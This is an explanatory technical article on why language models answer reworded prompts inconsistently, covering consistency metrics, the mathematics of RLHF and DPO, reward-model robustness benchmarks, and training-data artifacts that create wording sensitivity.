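# Preference training to make language models answer reworded prompts consistently

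## What does it mean to answer a reworded prompt consistently, and how is it measured?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, respond to written prompts with text. People phrase the same request in many ways, and a model that answers one phrasing correctly often gets another wrong. Researchers have measured this fault since at least 2021 and have tried several ways to train models to avoid it. One is preference training, in which a model learns from rankings of answers instead of a single given answer per prompt.

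In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) put a question in two wordings to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Asked "When is the Earth closest to the Sun?", the model correctly answered January, with the closest approach around 3 January. Asked "At what point is the Earth nearest to the Sun?", it answered that the Earth is closest at aphelion, around 4 July. Aphelion is the point of the orbit farthest from the Sun, so the second answer is wrong whether the question asks for a date or a place in the orbit. The model could evidently produce the right date, as it did for the first wording. After further training on sets of reworded questions, it answered January both times.

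A *rewording*, or paraphrase, is a version of a prompt that has the same meaning and so should get the same answer. A prompt and its rewordings form a *paraphrase group*. *Consistency* is the degree to which a model's answers to a paraphrase group agree in meaning, whether or not they are correct. *Accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct. *Consistency in Language Models*, a survey by Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), found no agreed definition of consistency. It lists senses that range from obeying the rules of logic (such as giving opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation) to holding stable moral values, and it calls the sense used here semantic consistency.

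A model should answer two prompts the same way only when both call for the same answer. The Chain of Guidance paper mentions two nearly identical questions about when *The Simpsons* first aired on television, one about the animated shorts (1987) and one about the half-hour show (1989). A model that gave the same date for both would get at least one wrong. Creative prompts may have no single answer to agree on. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) had models invent alien creatures and found that the novelty of the creatures depended on the wording of the prompt. This makes the models harder to score, but it is hardly a fault in them.

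A model can also be consistently wrong. If Llama 2 had answered July to both questions, its answers would have been perfectly consistent and both wrong. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report similar behavior in *Chunky Post-Training*. When a user typed "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the right answer. They looked for failures of this general kind in several commercial models, made 20 slightly altered versions of each prompt that had triggered one, and found that the failure rate dropped only marginally. A test that checks only whether answers agree across wordings could miss many such errors.

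High accuracy guarantees some consistency, because a model that answers each of two wordings correctly 95% of the time must answer both correctly at least 90% of the time. But a model can be highly consistent without being accurate. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, concluded that the two properties do not correlate. Their clearest evidence came from OPT, a family of older Meta models. From the smallest model they tested to the largest, agreement across rewordings rose from about 4% to 24% of answer pairs, while the answers' overlap with the true ones fell slightly. Later measurements on stronger models show both properties rising with model size, so the conclusion is probably too strong as a general rule, and it is safer to say that one can improve without the other.

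### The training methods, in words

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, so they train it further.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model on prompts and their desired answers, so that it becomes more likely to reproduce those answers. For the question about the Earth's orbit, a training example would pair the question with a sentence that names early January.

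Preference training starts from *preference pairs*, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a mark showing which is better. People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and for many requests, such as a letter of condolence or a summary, no ideal answer exists. Developers can use a large set of these pairs to train a *reward model*, a second model trained to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has read.

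In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, the language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Developers usually do this after supervised fine-tuning. The scores are based on human judgements, and in ordinary RLHF people make those judgements by comparing answers to the same prompt in the same words.

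### Measures of agreement

Suppose a model receives five rewordings of one question and its answers are A, A, A, B and C. How consistent is that?

*Pairwise agreement* is the oldest of the measures in common use. Raj and colleagues credit it to Elazar and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021 for models that fill in a missing word. It is the share of all possible pairs of answers that match. If the five answers are A, A, A, B and C, they make ten pairs, and only the three pairs of As match, so the score is 3/10. This is lower than the 3/5 share of answers that are A because B and C each disagree with all four other answers. The score is the chance that two different wordings, picked at random from the group, get the same answer.

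The original measure counts two answers as matching only when they use identical words. This works for single-word answers but fails for sentences, as Raj and colleagues show with "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite", which share no words. They kept the averaging over pairs but replaced the test for identical words with a similarity function, which scores how closely two answers agree in meaning. They tried a classifier that estimates whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), the same classifier used to detect contradiction, and a model trained to recognise paraphrases.

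The *share of the largest agreeing group*, also called the mode share, is a cruder measure. Three of the five answers are A, so the mode share is 3/5.

*Entropy* measures how widely the answers scatter. To calculate it, one sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning, multiplies each group's share of the answers by the base-2 logarithm of one over that share, and adds up the results. The group of As contributes 0.44 and the two single answers 0.46 each, for a total of about 1.37 bits. Entropy is zero when all five answers fall into one group and 2.32 bits when all five differ, so lower entropy means more consistency.

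The measures do not always rank two sets of answers alike:

| Answers to five rewordings | Pairwise agreement | Largest-group share | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, B, C | 3/10 | 3/5 | 1.37 |
| A, A, A, B, B | 4/10 | 3/5 | 0.97 |
| A, A, A, A, C | 6/10 | 4/5 | 0.72 |

The largest-group share is the same in the first two rows, even though a model that switches between two answers is more predictable than one that switches among three.

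None of these consistency scores depends on which answer is right. If A is correct, the model in the first row has an accuracy of 3/5 across the wordings, and if B is correct, 1/5, but its consistency scores are the same either way. The *gap between best and worst wording* does depend on correctness. It compares a model's total on a test when each question is given in its most favourable wording with its total when each is given in its least favourable. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the upper total as the share of questions the model gets right under at least one wording, and the lower as the share it gets right under all of them. A range is useful because a single score may reflect only a lucky wording, an argument that *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) attributes to several earlier groups.

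The gap between the upper and lower totals tends to widen as a test adds wordings. Each added wording gives the model another chance to succeed once and another chance to fail once, so the upper total can only rise and the lower total can only fall. A study with ten wordings per question will therefore tend to report a wider gap than a study with three, even for the same model. Pairwise agreement does not systematically rise or fall as wordings are added. A later paper by the same team, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), addresses the problem by estimating both totals for a fixed number of wordings, usually five.

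### Checking the measures against people

A similarity function is only useful if its results match human judgments of what counts as the same answer. For their 2023 paper, Raj and colleagues asked three volunteers to label pairs of answers to 100 questions as consistent or inconsistent. A model had produced the answers in each pair from different rewordings of the same question. The volunteers agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.9. This statistic discounts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly.

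The automatic measures varied widely in how well they correlated with these human labels. The correlation was 0.83 for entropy, 0.73 for entailment, 0.55 for the paraphrase detector, 0.26 for simple word overlap and 0.14 for overlap of named people and places. These results seem to be strong evidence against counting shared words. The ranking of the better measures is less certain, because the labels came from only three volunteers and all the answers came from one model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, on one set of questions (TruthfulQA, which collects questions that invite popular misconceptions).

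Any error by the similarity judge, the component that decides whether two answers mean the same thing, becomes an error in the consistency score. Raj and colleagues call this a key limitation of their approach. The table above shows how much one error can matter. If the true pattern is A, A, A, A, C, but the judge treats one A as a different answer because it says "around 3 January" instead of "early January", the recorded pattern becomes A, A, A, B, C and pairwise agreement falls from 6/10 to 3/10. A judge can also wrongly raise the score, for example by missing a "not" and treating opposite answers as the same.

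Many researchers now use a language model as the judge, but the judge can also respond inconsistently when its own prompt is reworded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by rewriting the instructions given to AI judges in four further ways. The versions were close in meaning (0.93 on a standard scale of sentence similarity), yet the judges' verdicts showed low agreement across versions.

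The rewordings also need checking, because a model is not at fault for answering differently when a supposed rewording changes the question. Both papers by Faghih and colleagues generate rewordings with a language model, discard those that nearly copy the original, and keep only those that automatic checks find equivalent to it. In the later paper, human annotators agreed with this filter on roughly 97 to 98% of pairs. That agreement is high, but small errors add up over a group. If every disagreement were a bad rewording that had slipped through at random, a group with seven rewordings would contain at least one bad one 13 to 20% of the time. The real distortion should be smaller, because not every bad rewording changes whether the model succeeds, but a reported inconsistency of a few per cent could come from bad rewordings rather than the model.

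### How far current models still vary

Older figures are large and should be treated as historical. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) reports that in 2024 Cao and colleagues gave the models of the time ten paraphrases of each query and found that performance varied by up to 45% between equivalent prompts.

More recent work finds that rewording a prompt barely changes average accuracy but changes many individual answers. In the first of their two papers, from July 2026, Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual questions and mathematics, with settings that suppress random variation in the output. Accuracy on the rewordings mostly stayed within five percentage points of accuracy on the original questions, but in up to 47% of paraphrase groups the model's answers did not all receive the same grade. For GPT-4.1 (2025), the strongest model tested, this happened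 in 21% of groups on TruthfulQA, 30% on SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 15% on GSM8K (school mathematics). Average accuracy changes little because the gains and losses cancel out. For example, a small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, got exactly the same TruthfulQA score from its answers to the original questions as from the majority verdict over all wordings, although the two verdicts differed on 23% of the questions.

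Their October paper covers more than twenty models, up to GPT-5.4-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2026. For the median model, success depended on the wording for 55% of TruthfulQA questions, 37% of questions in MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), and 20 to 24% of items in two mathematics tests and a test of calling software tools. On SimpleQA the share was only 6%, because most of the questions were too hard for every model, whatever the wording.

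Some of this variation could be chance, since a language model usually picks its words with some randomness and may answer even an unchanged prompt differently the second time. To separate chance from the effect of wording, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and drew five answers per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, two answers to different wordings were more likely to differ in correctness than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%, so rewording added a good deal to the variation from repeated sampling. The exception was a model that got about 1% of its questions right and so had little room to vary.

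These were mostly small or middling models answering without extended reasoning, and the leading systems of late 2026 are much stronger. The nearest measurement for those systems is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google benchmark. It has 136 families of four simple tasks, such as counting objects in a picture or reordering a string of letters. The top five models got 96 to 98% of single attempts right. The chance of getting all four tasks in a family right, four times each, was lower: 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 85.8% for Gemini 4 Neon and 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, ninth of the 18 models tested, scored 93.4% on single attempts and 73.7% on this stricter measure.

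Part of that drop is arithmetic, since sixteen successes in a row are harder to achieve than one. But when a model failed in a family, it usually failed only one of the four tasks. Among the top twelve models, in 61 to 85% of the families with any failure, the model solved the other three tasks on every try. This resembles sensitivity to wording, but the four tasks are close variants that may have different answers, so they are not strictly rewordings. The designers also kept only tasks that at least one somewhat older model had failed, and more than half of the families use images, where most of the errors occur. On text alone, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97%. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which suggests that it was harder than the others. The figures probably overstate how often a plain change of wording would make these models fail in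 ordinary use.

Other evidence suggests that the strongest models answer fairly consistently. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three kinds of instruction. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8 and 98.0%. Because GPT-5 made so few errors, its answers can have changed from right to wrong or back on at most about 3% of questions between any two conditions. However, the test varied only the instructions around the questions, not the questions themselves. In a study of models that read medical images, *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), agreement across prompt wordings for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had a kappa of about 0.75 in one experiment and about 0.95 in another. Weaker open models varied far more in the second experiment. The two experiments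 used different prompts and inputs, so their kappas are not directly comparable, but they show how much a model's apparent consistency depends on the task.

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, show a similar spread. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divided each agent's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals, for 15 models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but sensitivity to rewording differed widely between models, with modest improvement in the latest ones. The rewordings imitate hurried users, including their typing errors, so the test is somewhat harsher than one that uses clean paraphrases. However, the ratio is lenient because an agent still gets a perfect score if rewording makes it fail ten tasks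 it had passed and pass ten it had failed.

Longer reasoning before the answer generally helps. On Kelly and colleagues' all-attempts score, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at maximum effort. The July paper by Faghih and colleagues found that reasoning improved both accuracy and stability in the Qwen 3 family. The October paper found a counterexample in the same family, where turning on reasoning lowered average accuracy on MMLU by only three points but lowered the share of questions the models got right under every wording by 10.9 points.

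## Why does ordinary preference training leave models sensitive to wording?

In ordinary preference training, raters compare answers to a single wording of a prompt. If the model answers "January" to one wording of a question and "July" to another, raters have no way to mark the inconsistency, so the resulting data don't record it.

### From preferences to a trained model

Developers usually assume that every answer y to a prompt x has a *reward* r(x, y), a number that stands for how good people find it. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns two rewards into the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B:

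P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

The chance that the rater picks A depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and about 95% when it is higher by 3. Developers train a reward model by adjusting it until its predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

When RLHF trains the language model on these rewards, it also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. Without the penalty, the model could drift into kinds of text that the reward model cannot judge, or settle on a single high-scoring answer. The weight of the penalty is called β (beta). As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, known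 as the optimal policy, is:

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here p₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, p(y | x) is the probability after training, and Z(x) is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. The larger β is, the less these factors differ between answers, and the closer the trained model stays to the starting model.

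*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, the method that the paper introduced, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula above gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β log[p(y | x)/p₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula makes Z(x) cancel, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. For a pair in which the rater preferred A, this leaves a loss that the language model can minimise directly:

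loss = −log σ( β log[p(A | x)/p₀(A | x)] − β log[p(B | x)/p₀(B | x)] )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as A becomes more likely relative to B than it was at the start.

### Two consequences for reworded prompts

What follows is a derivation from these published formulas, not an experimental result.

Adding a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt changes the rewards of both answers in a pair by the same amount, so the gap between them and the predicted choice stay the same. The optimal policy does not change either, because Z(x) absorbs the extra factor. Rafailov and colleagues state both facts as lemmas. A reward model could therefore add 10 points to every answer to "When is the Earth closest to the Sun?" and take 10 points from every answer to "At what point is the Earth nearest to the Sun?", and it would fit the preference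 data as well as before.

Developers therefore cannot learn from the preference data how an answer under one wording compares with an answer under another. Each term of the DPO loss contains a single prompt x, and no term grows when the model's answers to two wordings disagree. The same is true of GRPO in its ordinary form, since it compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it to prefer January under one wording will often make January more likely under similar wordings too, but the loss does not penalise the model when this side effect fails to occur.

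Now suppose that the reward is ideal and gives each answer the same score under every wording. Dividing the optimal-policy formula for A by the one for B removes Z(x):

p(A | x)/p(B | x) = [p₀(A | x)/p₀(B | x)] × exp([r(x, A) − r(x, B)]/β)

Training multiplies the odds of A against B by the same factor under every wording. If the odds were nine times higher under one wording than under another before training, they are still nine times higher afterwards.

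Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the starting model gives A a probability of 0.8 under one wording and 0.3 under another. The odds of A are then 4 to 1 and 3 to 7. With a reward gap of 1 in favour of A and β = 1, training multiplies both odds by e, about 2.72, which raises the probabilities to 0.92 and 0.54. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and both probabilities are almost 1.

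| Reward of A minus reward of B | β | P(A), first wording | P(A), second wording | Chance that the two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.1 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0 | any | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

These values of β are all realistic, since Rafailov and colleagues tried settings from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment. The effect of training depends on the reward gap divided by β, so a low β does not guarantee agreement between the two wordings. If raters pick A over B only 52.5% of the time, the gap is 0.1, and training with β = 0.1 again ends at 0.92 and 0.54. If raters are evenly split, training changes neither probability.

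How inconsistent the probabilities 0.92 and 0.54 are depends on how one measures consistency. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it now answers A under both wordings, whereas before training it answered A under one and B under the other. In this example, a gap of more than about 0.85 times β is enough to make the answers match. If the model samples its answers according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, the two answers still differ almost half the time.

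Ordinary preference training can remove a good deal of inconsistency as a by-product. When raters clearly favour one answer, training pushes the model towards it under every wording in the training data, so its answers vary less. (If raters always pick A, only an infinite reward gap between A and the alternative fits their choices exactly, and the optimal model always answers A.) Training helps least when raters are indifferent or evenly divided. In those cases, ranking answers by their agreement across wordings could help, because it would push the model towards one answer when the ordinary reward does not.

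The formulas describe a perfectly trained model, which real training doesn't produce. They also optimistically assume that the reward gap is the same under both wordings.

### Do reward models judge stably?

If a reward model scores A 1 point above B under the first wording and 1 point below B under the second, the same formula with β = 1 raises the probability of A from 0.8 to 0.92 under the first wording and lowers it from 0.3 to 0.14 under the second, so preference training makes the model less consistent. With β = 0.1, the model would almost always answer A to the first wording and B to the second. A low β removes the starting model's differences between wordings but makes the trained model copy the reward model's preferences, including its mistakes.

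A good reward model should be *sensitive*, changing its score when a small change in wording changes the meaning, and *invariant*, keeping its score when the wording changes but the meaning does not. These two properties are in tension. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly invariant, but useless because it could not tell good answers from bad ones.

#### Sensitivity to real differences

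Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested sensitivity in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* with Contrast Instructions, a benchmark of paired prompts that look alike but call for different answers. One pair, for example, asks what RAM and ROM stand for in computing, in separate questions. They drew the pairs automatically from four datasets for question answering, translation, summarisation and tweet rewriting. They kept pairs with similarity scores between 0.75 and 0.9 from a sentence-comparison model, so that the prompts would be close but not equivalent.

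The benchmark has two scores, and chance is 50% on both. The first measures how often the reward model, given one prompt, scores that prompt's proper answer above the answer to the other prompt. The second measures how often it scores an answer higher with the correct prompt than with the other one. Reward models built on LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, averaged 53.6% on the first and 49.4% on the second. On a sample of 100 examples, the majority vote of three of the researchers was right about 82% of the time.

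The result on the second score is less surprising because that score compares rewards for two different prompts. Ordinary preference training leaves this comparison undetermined, since the reward can include any term that depends only on the prompt. A reward model could therefore rank the answers to each prompt perfectly and still fail on the second score. The 53.6% on the first score is more worrying, because that score compares two answers to one prompt, as ordinary training does. The same models picked the preferred answer in 75.6% of ordinary test pairs, so a respectable score on the usual test did not show that they could distinguish RAM from ROM.

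Shen and colleagues tried two remedies, ConvexDA and RewardFusion. ConvexDA makes five variants of each training example by replacing words in the answers with synonyms, then trains on one of the most distinctive variants instead of the original. When the reward model is in use, RewardFusion averages an answer's score with the scores of very similar training examples. Together they raised the two benchmark scores to 57.3% and 54.1%, still much closer to guessing than to the human level.

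Training directly on examples in the contrast format worked better. Shen and colleagues report that it raised the scores to 64.2% and 62.9%, while accuracy on ordinary preference pairs rose by only one point. They call this comparison unfair because the training examples had the same form as the test.

Shen and colleagues then used a reward model of this third kind, rather than the two remedies, to train a chatbot on questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Human raters compared its answers to 500 questions with those of a chatbot trained on the ordinary reward model. They preferred the new chatbot's answer in 42.2% of cases and the old one's in 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. The new chatbot's answers scored higher for usefulness (57.8% against 50.9%), but hardly higher for factuality (50.0% against 49.1%) and no higher for relevance. This suggests that flaws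 in a reward model carry over to the chatbot it trains. The raters did not test whether the new chatbot answered reworded questions more consistently. Shen and colleagues use "consistency" to mean the reward model's ability to match prompts with answers, not agreement across rewordings.

#### Invariance to wording

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite property in *reWordBench*. They started from RewardBench, a standard test on which the best reward models score 95% or more, and altered its prompts and answers in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. One alteration is plain paraphrase, in which "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" becomes "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea" and the two answers are paraphrased too. Others add typing errors, put quotation marks around the text or translate it into Spanish and back several times.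 Some are closer to attacks, such as adding a comment that reads "bad" after each line of the correct program.

All ten leading reward models tested, both large and small, lost accuracy, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the seven models of one type, the one with the highest original score lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

One of the clearest failures involved an accidental formatting difference in RewardBench's mathematics questions. The final result is always in a box in the correct solution and under the heading "Answer" in the wrong one. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the reward models' accuracy fell from more than 95% to as low as 73%, so the models had evidently been relying partly on the box.

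Their remedy adds a term to the loss of the reward model. For each training example, with human score s, they have a language model write a paraphrase y′ of the answer y, and then minimise:

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first part fits the human score. The second penalises the reward model for scoring the paraphrase differently, and α, which they set to 10, controls the weight of this penalty. They call the result a regularised reward model. The table compares its percentage accuracy with that of a model trained in the ordinary way, and shows how many points each lost when the only change to the test was paraphrasing.

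| Part of the test | Original inputs, ordinary → regularised | All altered inputs, ordinary → regularised | Loss under paraphrase, ordinary → regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 4.9 → 5.5 |

Training on paraphrases alone also helped with quite different kinds of alteration. The average drop in accuracy from all the other alterations shrank by about half, from 15.9 to 8.3 points in Chat and from 17.1 to 8.9 in Chat Hard. This is good evidence that rewarding stable scores can also help with changes not used in training. Adding the same paraphrases as ordinary training examples, without the second term in the loss, helped less. Accuracy on altered Chat inputs was then 80.8%, compared with 82.6% for the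 regularised model.

But the size of the drop in accuracy can make a model look more robust than it is, because the drop is also smaller if the model starts lower. The regularised model did worse than the ordinary model on the original inputs in all four parts. In Safety it also did worse on the altered inputs, so its smaller drop there came entirely from starting lower. In Chat Hard and Reasoning, its accuracy fell about as much under plain paraphrase as the ordinary model's did, even though paraphrase was the only alteration it was trained on, so it probably ranked paraphrased answers correctly less often than the ordinary model.

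The regularised model was still better at choosing answers. Wu and colleagues had a language model write 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. In a second experiment, they trained the language model on the answers chosen this way. In both experiments, a judge preferred the results obtained with the regularised model, in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was the same language model that had written the paraphrases.

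The main limitation for reworded prompts is that the regularised model was trained only on paraphrased answers. Wu and colleagues report that paraphrasing the prompts as well did worse in early experiments, but they do not explain why.

#### Both properties at once

*RMGAP*, a benchmark by Zhou and Li (2026), comes closest to testing whether a reward model is sensitive to a prompt's wording, because it rewords the prompt while keeping the answers fixed. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers to the same task in different styles, for example a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation for teenagers. Each answer is the best choice for one prompt, which is written in three ways. A good reward model should change its ranking of the answers when the prompt asks for a different style, but not when the prompt is only reworded.

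The most accurate of the 24 reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, picked the more suitable of two answers 70% of the time. It ranked the four answers in the same order under all three wordings in 58% of cases. Larger general-purpose models were far less stable when Zhou and Li asked them to write out a full ranking. Qwen3-235B matched the Skywork model's accuracy but gave the same ranking under all three wordings only 16% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 10% of the time. When the two models scored each answer separately, they became more stable (40% and 42%) but less accurate (58% and 53%).

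The measure is strict, since four answers have 24 possible orders and swapping two mediocre answers counts as a failure even if the best answer stays on top. The answers also differ in style rather than correctness, so the ranking of January against July might well be more consistent. Still, the assumption that a reward model gives the same score gap under every wording clearly fails for many of the models developers would use to train others.

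#### The reward inside a DPO model

In DPO, the language model itself serves as the reward model, so there is no separate reward model that could be unstable. Its implied reward for an answer is β log[p(y | x)/p₀(y | x)], the quantity that appears in the loss. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared this implied reward with ordinary reward models built from the same language models and trained with the same data and loss.

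In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed, marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. After training, both kinds of reward model ranked these answers perfectly. The researchers then replaced the answers with paraphrases. The ordinary reward models still got 100% right, but the implied rewards got only about 2% right, far below the 50% expected if training had no effect on the paraphrases. Training the model to prefer one way of agreeing had made it rate other ways of agreeing below disagreement.

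This happens because DPO changes the probabilities of particular words. Raising the probability of one opening word lowers the probability of other words in that position, which are often the words of a paraphrase. An ordinary reward model instead computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. In broader tests on six models, ordinary reward models again did better on paraphrased and translated answers. DPO's implied rewards did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code.

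These experiments reworded the answers and kept the prompts fixed. The analysis suggests that rewording prompts is less of a problem, because prompts affect the implied reward mainly through the model's internal representation. If two wordings of a prompt have similar representations and the answer uses the same words, a DPO step on one wording should also help on the other. This is less certain when the model phrases its answers differently for each wording, as it often does with longer answers.

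### How training data can create sensitivity to wording

Some of the differences in how a model responds to different wordings come from pretraining, but developers also add new ones in later training. Murray and colleagues, who found that Claude Haiku 4.5 rejects correct sums, traced several such habits to the data used in later training. Developers assemble these data from many separate sets, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the prompts in one set share an accidental feature, such as a phrase or a format, the model may learn to produce the behaviour whenever that feature appears.

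Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have published all of its training data. About 250 of its training prompts ask when someone invented a thing they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the desired answer corrects the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to object to the form of the question. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it wrongly replied that he did not. To check the cause, the researchers trained models on different mixtures of the data. Removing the corrections, or adding questions of the same form about real inventions, made the false objections rarer.

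In other cases, wording alone triggered the behavior. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the Tülu 3 data, and 85% of those uses are in a single set of programming exercises. The finished model tends to include unrequested computer code when it answers prompts written in elaborate, formal language. When the researchers rewrote logic questions in the format of another training set, with labels such as "Context:", Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Another open model, Qwen2 7B, hardly changed, which suggests that Tülu 3's own data caused the change.

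Whether Haiku denies a correct sum can depend on a single word. Murray and colleagues asked it whether 2 + 5 = 7 in dozens of ways, 20 times each. It never denied the sum when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?", but always did when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?". "Does 2+5=7?" also led to denials, while "Can 2+5=7?" did not. They found no clear pattern among the wordings that failed. Because Anthropic does not publish its training data, they could not trace this habit to a source as they did with Tülu 3.

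Tülu 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and its developers released a copy of the model after each stage. The accidental habits came from the supervised stage. They generally persisted in the later copies, though some became stronger and others weaker in ways the researchers could not predict. They also persisted in larger versions of the model, up to 405 billion parameters.

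This is roughly what the optimal-policy formula predicts. The habits are part of p₀, and preference training removes them only where they clearly lower the reward. Tülu 3 often ends its solution with "I hope it is correct" if a mathematics problem comes in two numbered parts, because more than 100,000 training examples do so. A rater comparing two solutions has little reason to care about that phrase. But the formula matches these results only loosely. Some of the habits grew stronger during DPO, which may be because the preference data, which Murray and colleagues did not vary, contains accidental patterns of its own.

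### Agreement as a signal where correctness is in dispute

Raters can be evenly split because two answers are equally good, because their judgements are noisy, or because nobody knows which answer is right. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher interested in making models better at philosophy, argues in a blog post that consistency could be especially useful in the last case. For example, people disagree about whether insects are conscious, so developers can't reliably reward the right answer. But people on both sides can agree that a model should give the same answer to "Are insects conscious?" and "Do insects have conscious experiences?".

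Such a signal would also be easy to produce, since language models can write the questions and the rewordings, and a program can compare the answers if they are probabilities or multiple-choice selections. Rewording is the simplest case, but Oesterheld also mentions rules that link different questions, for example that a model should never consider "A and B" more probable than A alone.

When raters are split evenly between A and B, ordinary training leaves the probabilities at 0.8 and 0.3. A preference for matching answers would penalise that difference without favouring either answer. But it would not show which answer is true, and a model could satisfy it by always answering A or always answering B. Oesterheld hopes more broadly that a model trained to be consistent would have to think the issues through more carefully, and so become better at philosophy in general.

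He reports a first, indirect test of that hope. He took a dataset in which models rate critiques on philosophical and similar topics, had models reword some of the critiques, and approved 398 rewordings by hand. He then measured how much each model's average rating changed with the wording, and compared this with how often the model ranked critiques wrongly. Across 32 models, those that made fewer ranking errors also tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.38. That figure excludes one extremely inconsistent model, and including it lowers the correlation to 0.19, which could easily be chance.

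We can learn little about training by comparing different models, because a stronger model may be better at both tasks for unrelated reasons. Oesterheld therefore also kept the model fixed and varied its instructions and the randomness of its output. Over 116 such settings of GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, the correlation was 0.24. This is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0095), but consistency accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ranking errors. With an older model, Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was practically zero (0.03). Oesterheld himself says that choosing among random instructions is a very crude substitute for training.

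A judge could be perfectly consistent just by giving every critique the same rating, so he divided each judge's inconsistency by the overall spread of its ratings. This removes the advantage of constant ratings but creates a smaller one for judges that often give extreme ratings, because these increase the spread without making it harder to be consistent.

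## How can agreement across rewordings be turned into preference data?

A preference pair ranks two answers to one prompt, but consistency is a relation between answers to different prompts. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training models on self-consistency and trace several other faults of language models to the same mismatch. They propose scoring the answers to related prompts jointly, for example by giving each pair of answers 0 if they agree and −1 if they don't. For the answers A, A, A, B, C, seven of the ten pairs disagree, so the average score is −7/10, which equals the pairwise agreement rate of 3/10 minus 1.

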